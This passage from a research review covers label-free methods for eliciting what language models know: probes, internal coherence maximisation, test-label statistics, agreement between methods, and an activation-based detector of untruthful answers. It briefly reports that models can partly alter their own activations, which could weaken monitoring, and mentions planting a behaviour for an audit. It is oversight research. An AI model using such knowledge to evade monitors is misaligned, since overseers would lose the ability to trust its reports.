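Labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones could make up for each other's weaknesses, because the hard examples show which concepts matter in the new task and the easy labels help rule out concepts unrelated to truth. Canavan and colleagues tried training one probe on both by adding the supervised loss on number comparisons to the contrast-consistent search loss on the hard task.

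They also tried weighting the probes in their ensembles by how well each did on the easy questions, with a weight proportional to

e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

If there were only two probes, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights before scaling would be e⁴ and e¹, so the better probe would get 95% of the vote. This weighting helps only if success on easy questions predicts success on hard ones. A probe that tracked which number came first could do very well on the easy set and get most of the vote.

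These combinations sometimes outperformed the other methods, but none did so reliably across distracting features, unbalanced data and questions without answers. For example, an ensemble weighted by easy questions did relatively poorly on the maths in the mixture of maths and politics.

### A task on which the model beats people

Label-free methods can still outperform human judgement on some tasks. Wen and colleagues tested whether internal coherence maximisation could identify the man's post in pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the method's answers even though readers could not reliably work them out from the text.

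Five annotators labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8% accuracy and 100 test pairs with 60% accuracy. The margin of error on the test pairs is about 10 percentage points, so the annotators' true accuracy on them was probably between 50% and 70%. Training on the annotators' answers would have taught the model many of their mistakes. Internal coherence maximisation reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% using true labels.

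It is less clear how much the algorithm contributed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model was already right about 75% of the time with no examples in its prompt, and that adding many examples with true labels raised this to only about 78%. When they ran the original algorithm, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. They suspect that differences in the prompt explain part of the discrepancy.

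The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a model can contain information its annotators lack, but weaker evidence that this algorithm is needed to extract it. It also shows that people can sometimes check answers they could not judge themselves, if the correct answers come from another source. Researchers can create such a source by planting a behaviour in a model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. Many questions in scalable oversight have no independent source of correct answers.

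### How much a small set of test labels can show

Suppose a team can afford a few hundred human labels and uses all of them for testing. If a method fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 3/n. If the rate were higher, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time.

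| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a method with a 1% failure rate passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 67% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

With 40 control questions, like those Clark used to look for unwanted changes, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 7.5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 questions with no failures. With one failure in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

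A team can use 300 test labels to estimate how often a vector fails. Training on those labels instead might produce a better vector, but would not measure its failure rate. Test labels also work for any method, including one trained without labels, so the team can reuse them to compare several methods.

However, reusing the same labelled questions to compare many adapters can make one look better than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 adapters that each fail 7.5% of the time and tests them all on the same 40 questions. Each has about a 4% chance of passing every question, so, if their results are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one does. If one does, the team would wrongly conclude that it had found a better adapter. The team should use one set of labels to choose an adapter and another to test it.

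The tests also have to be independent and the labels correct. Forty rewordings of the same question provide much less evidence than 40 separate questions. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect method will appear to fail about six of 300 tests. If experts get a set of physics problems wrong 40% of the time, their labels could not establish a failure rate anywhere near 1%.

### Why the bound applies only to the kind of input tested

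The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the inputs people will use the method on. Suppose the method has no failures on 300 easy test questions, but 10% of the questions in real use are hard. The test then bounds the failure rate at 1% for easy questions but gives no bound for hard ones. If the method failed on every hard question, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%.

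*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions. Changing the style of language left the truth direction largely intact, but changing the question set did much more damage, even when both sets were exam questions. A team that tested its probe on one exam therefore could not assume that the same bound held for the other.

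Teams can spread their labels over several kinds of input, but this weakens the bound on the failure rate for each kind. With 300 labels divided equally among ten kinds, each kind gets 30 tests, and 30 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 10%. If the kinds differ in difficulty, spreading the labels still has an advantage over using all 300 on easy questions, because the team could see the failure rate rising before it reached questions that nobody can label.

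### When different methods agree

If people cannot label a question, they can still check whether several methods give the same answer. Clark relies on this kind of check in arguing for using methods that use output labels alongside methods that don't. Mallen and colleagues add that a new source of answers can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing ones, as long as its errors are not strongly correlated with theirs.

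The value of agreement depends on how often the methods make the same mistake. Here are three possible pairs of methods answering yes-or-no questions:

| Accuracy of each method | Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | Mostly shared | 75% | 15% | 90% | 83% |
| 95% | Independent | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% | 99.7% |

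The last two pairs agree about equally often, but when they agree, one pair is wrong 17% of the time and the other 0.3%. Without labels, a user couldn't tell the two pairs apart.

Agreement between methods can mislead, because they often use the same model and examples and so can share errors. Nearly all of Canavan and colleagues' methods made the same mistake on the political statements, so a vote among them would have given a confident wrong answer. Consistency within one source can also mislead. The annotators who judged the blog posts never contradicted themselves, but 40% of their test answers were wrong.

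Disagreements are easier to interpret, because if two methods give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. But a team that labels only disagreements will never find the errors that the methods share, so it should also label a random sample of the cases on which they agree. For the pair with mostly shared errors, labelling 20 such cases would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one mistake, if people can label them correctly.

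### Flagging unusual activations

When people cannot label any of the cases, they may still be able to detect that the model is processing an input in an unfamiliar way. Mallen and colleagues tested this with scores from probes at every layer. They calculated the average scores on Alice's easy questions and how the scores varied, individually and together. They then measured how far each new question's scores were from the average, relative to the usual variation. With only one layer, this would be the number of standard deviations from the average.

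This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. The detector was given no examples of untruthful behaviour, and both sets of test questions were hard, so it could not succeed just by detecting difficulty.

Models can also partly change their own activations when asked, which makes any reading of those activations less reliable. However, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects, in three of ten models, when the text stayed fixed.

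The detector flags differences from trusted examples, so a new topic or an unusual prompt might trigger it as well as a falsehood. A user also has to choose how unusual an input must be to raise an alarm, because AUROC does not set this threshold. If the threshold is too high, the detector will miss failures, and without labelled failures the user cannot measure how many.
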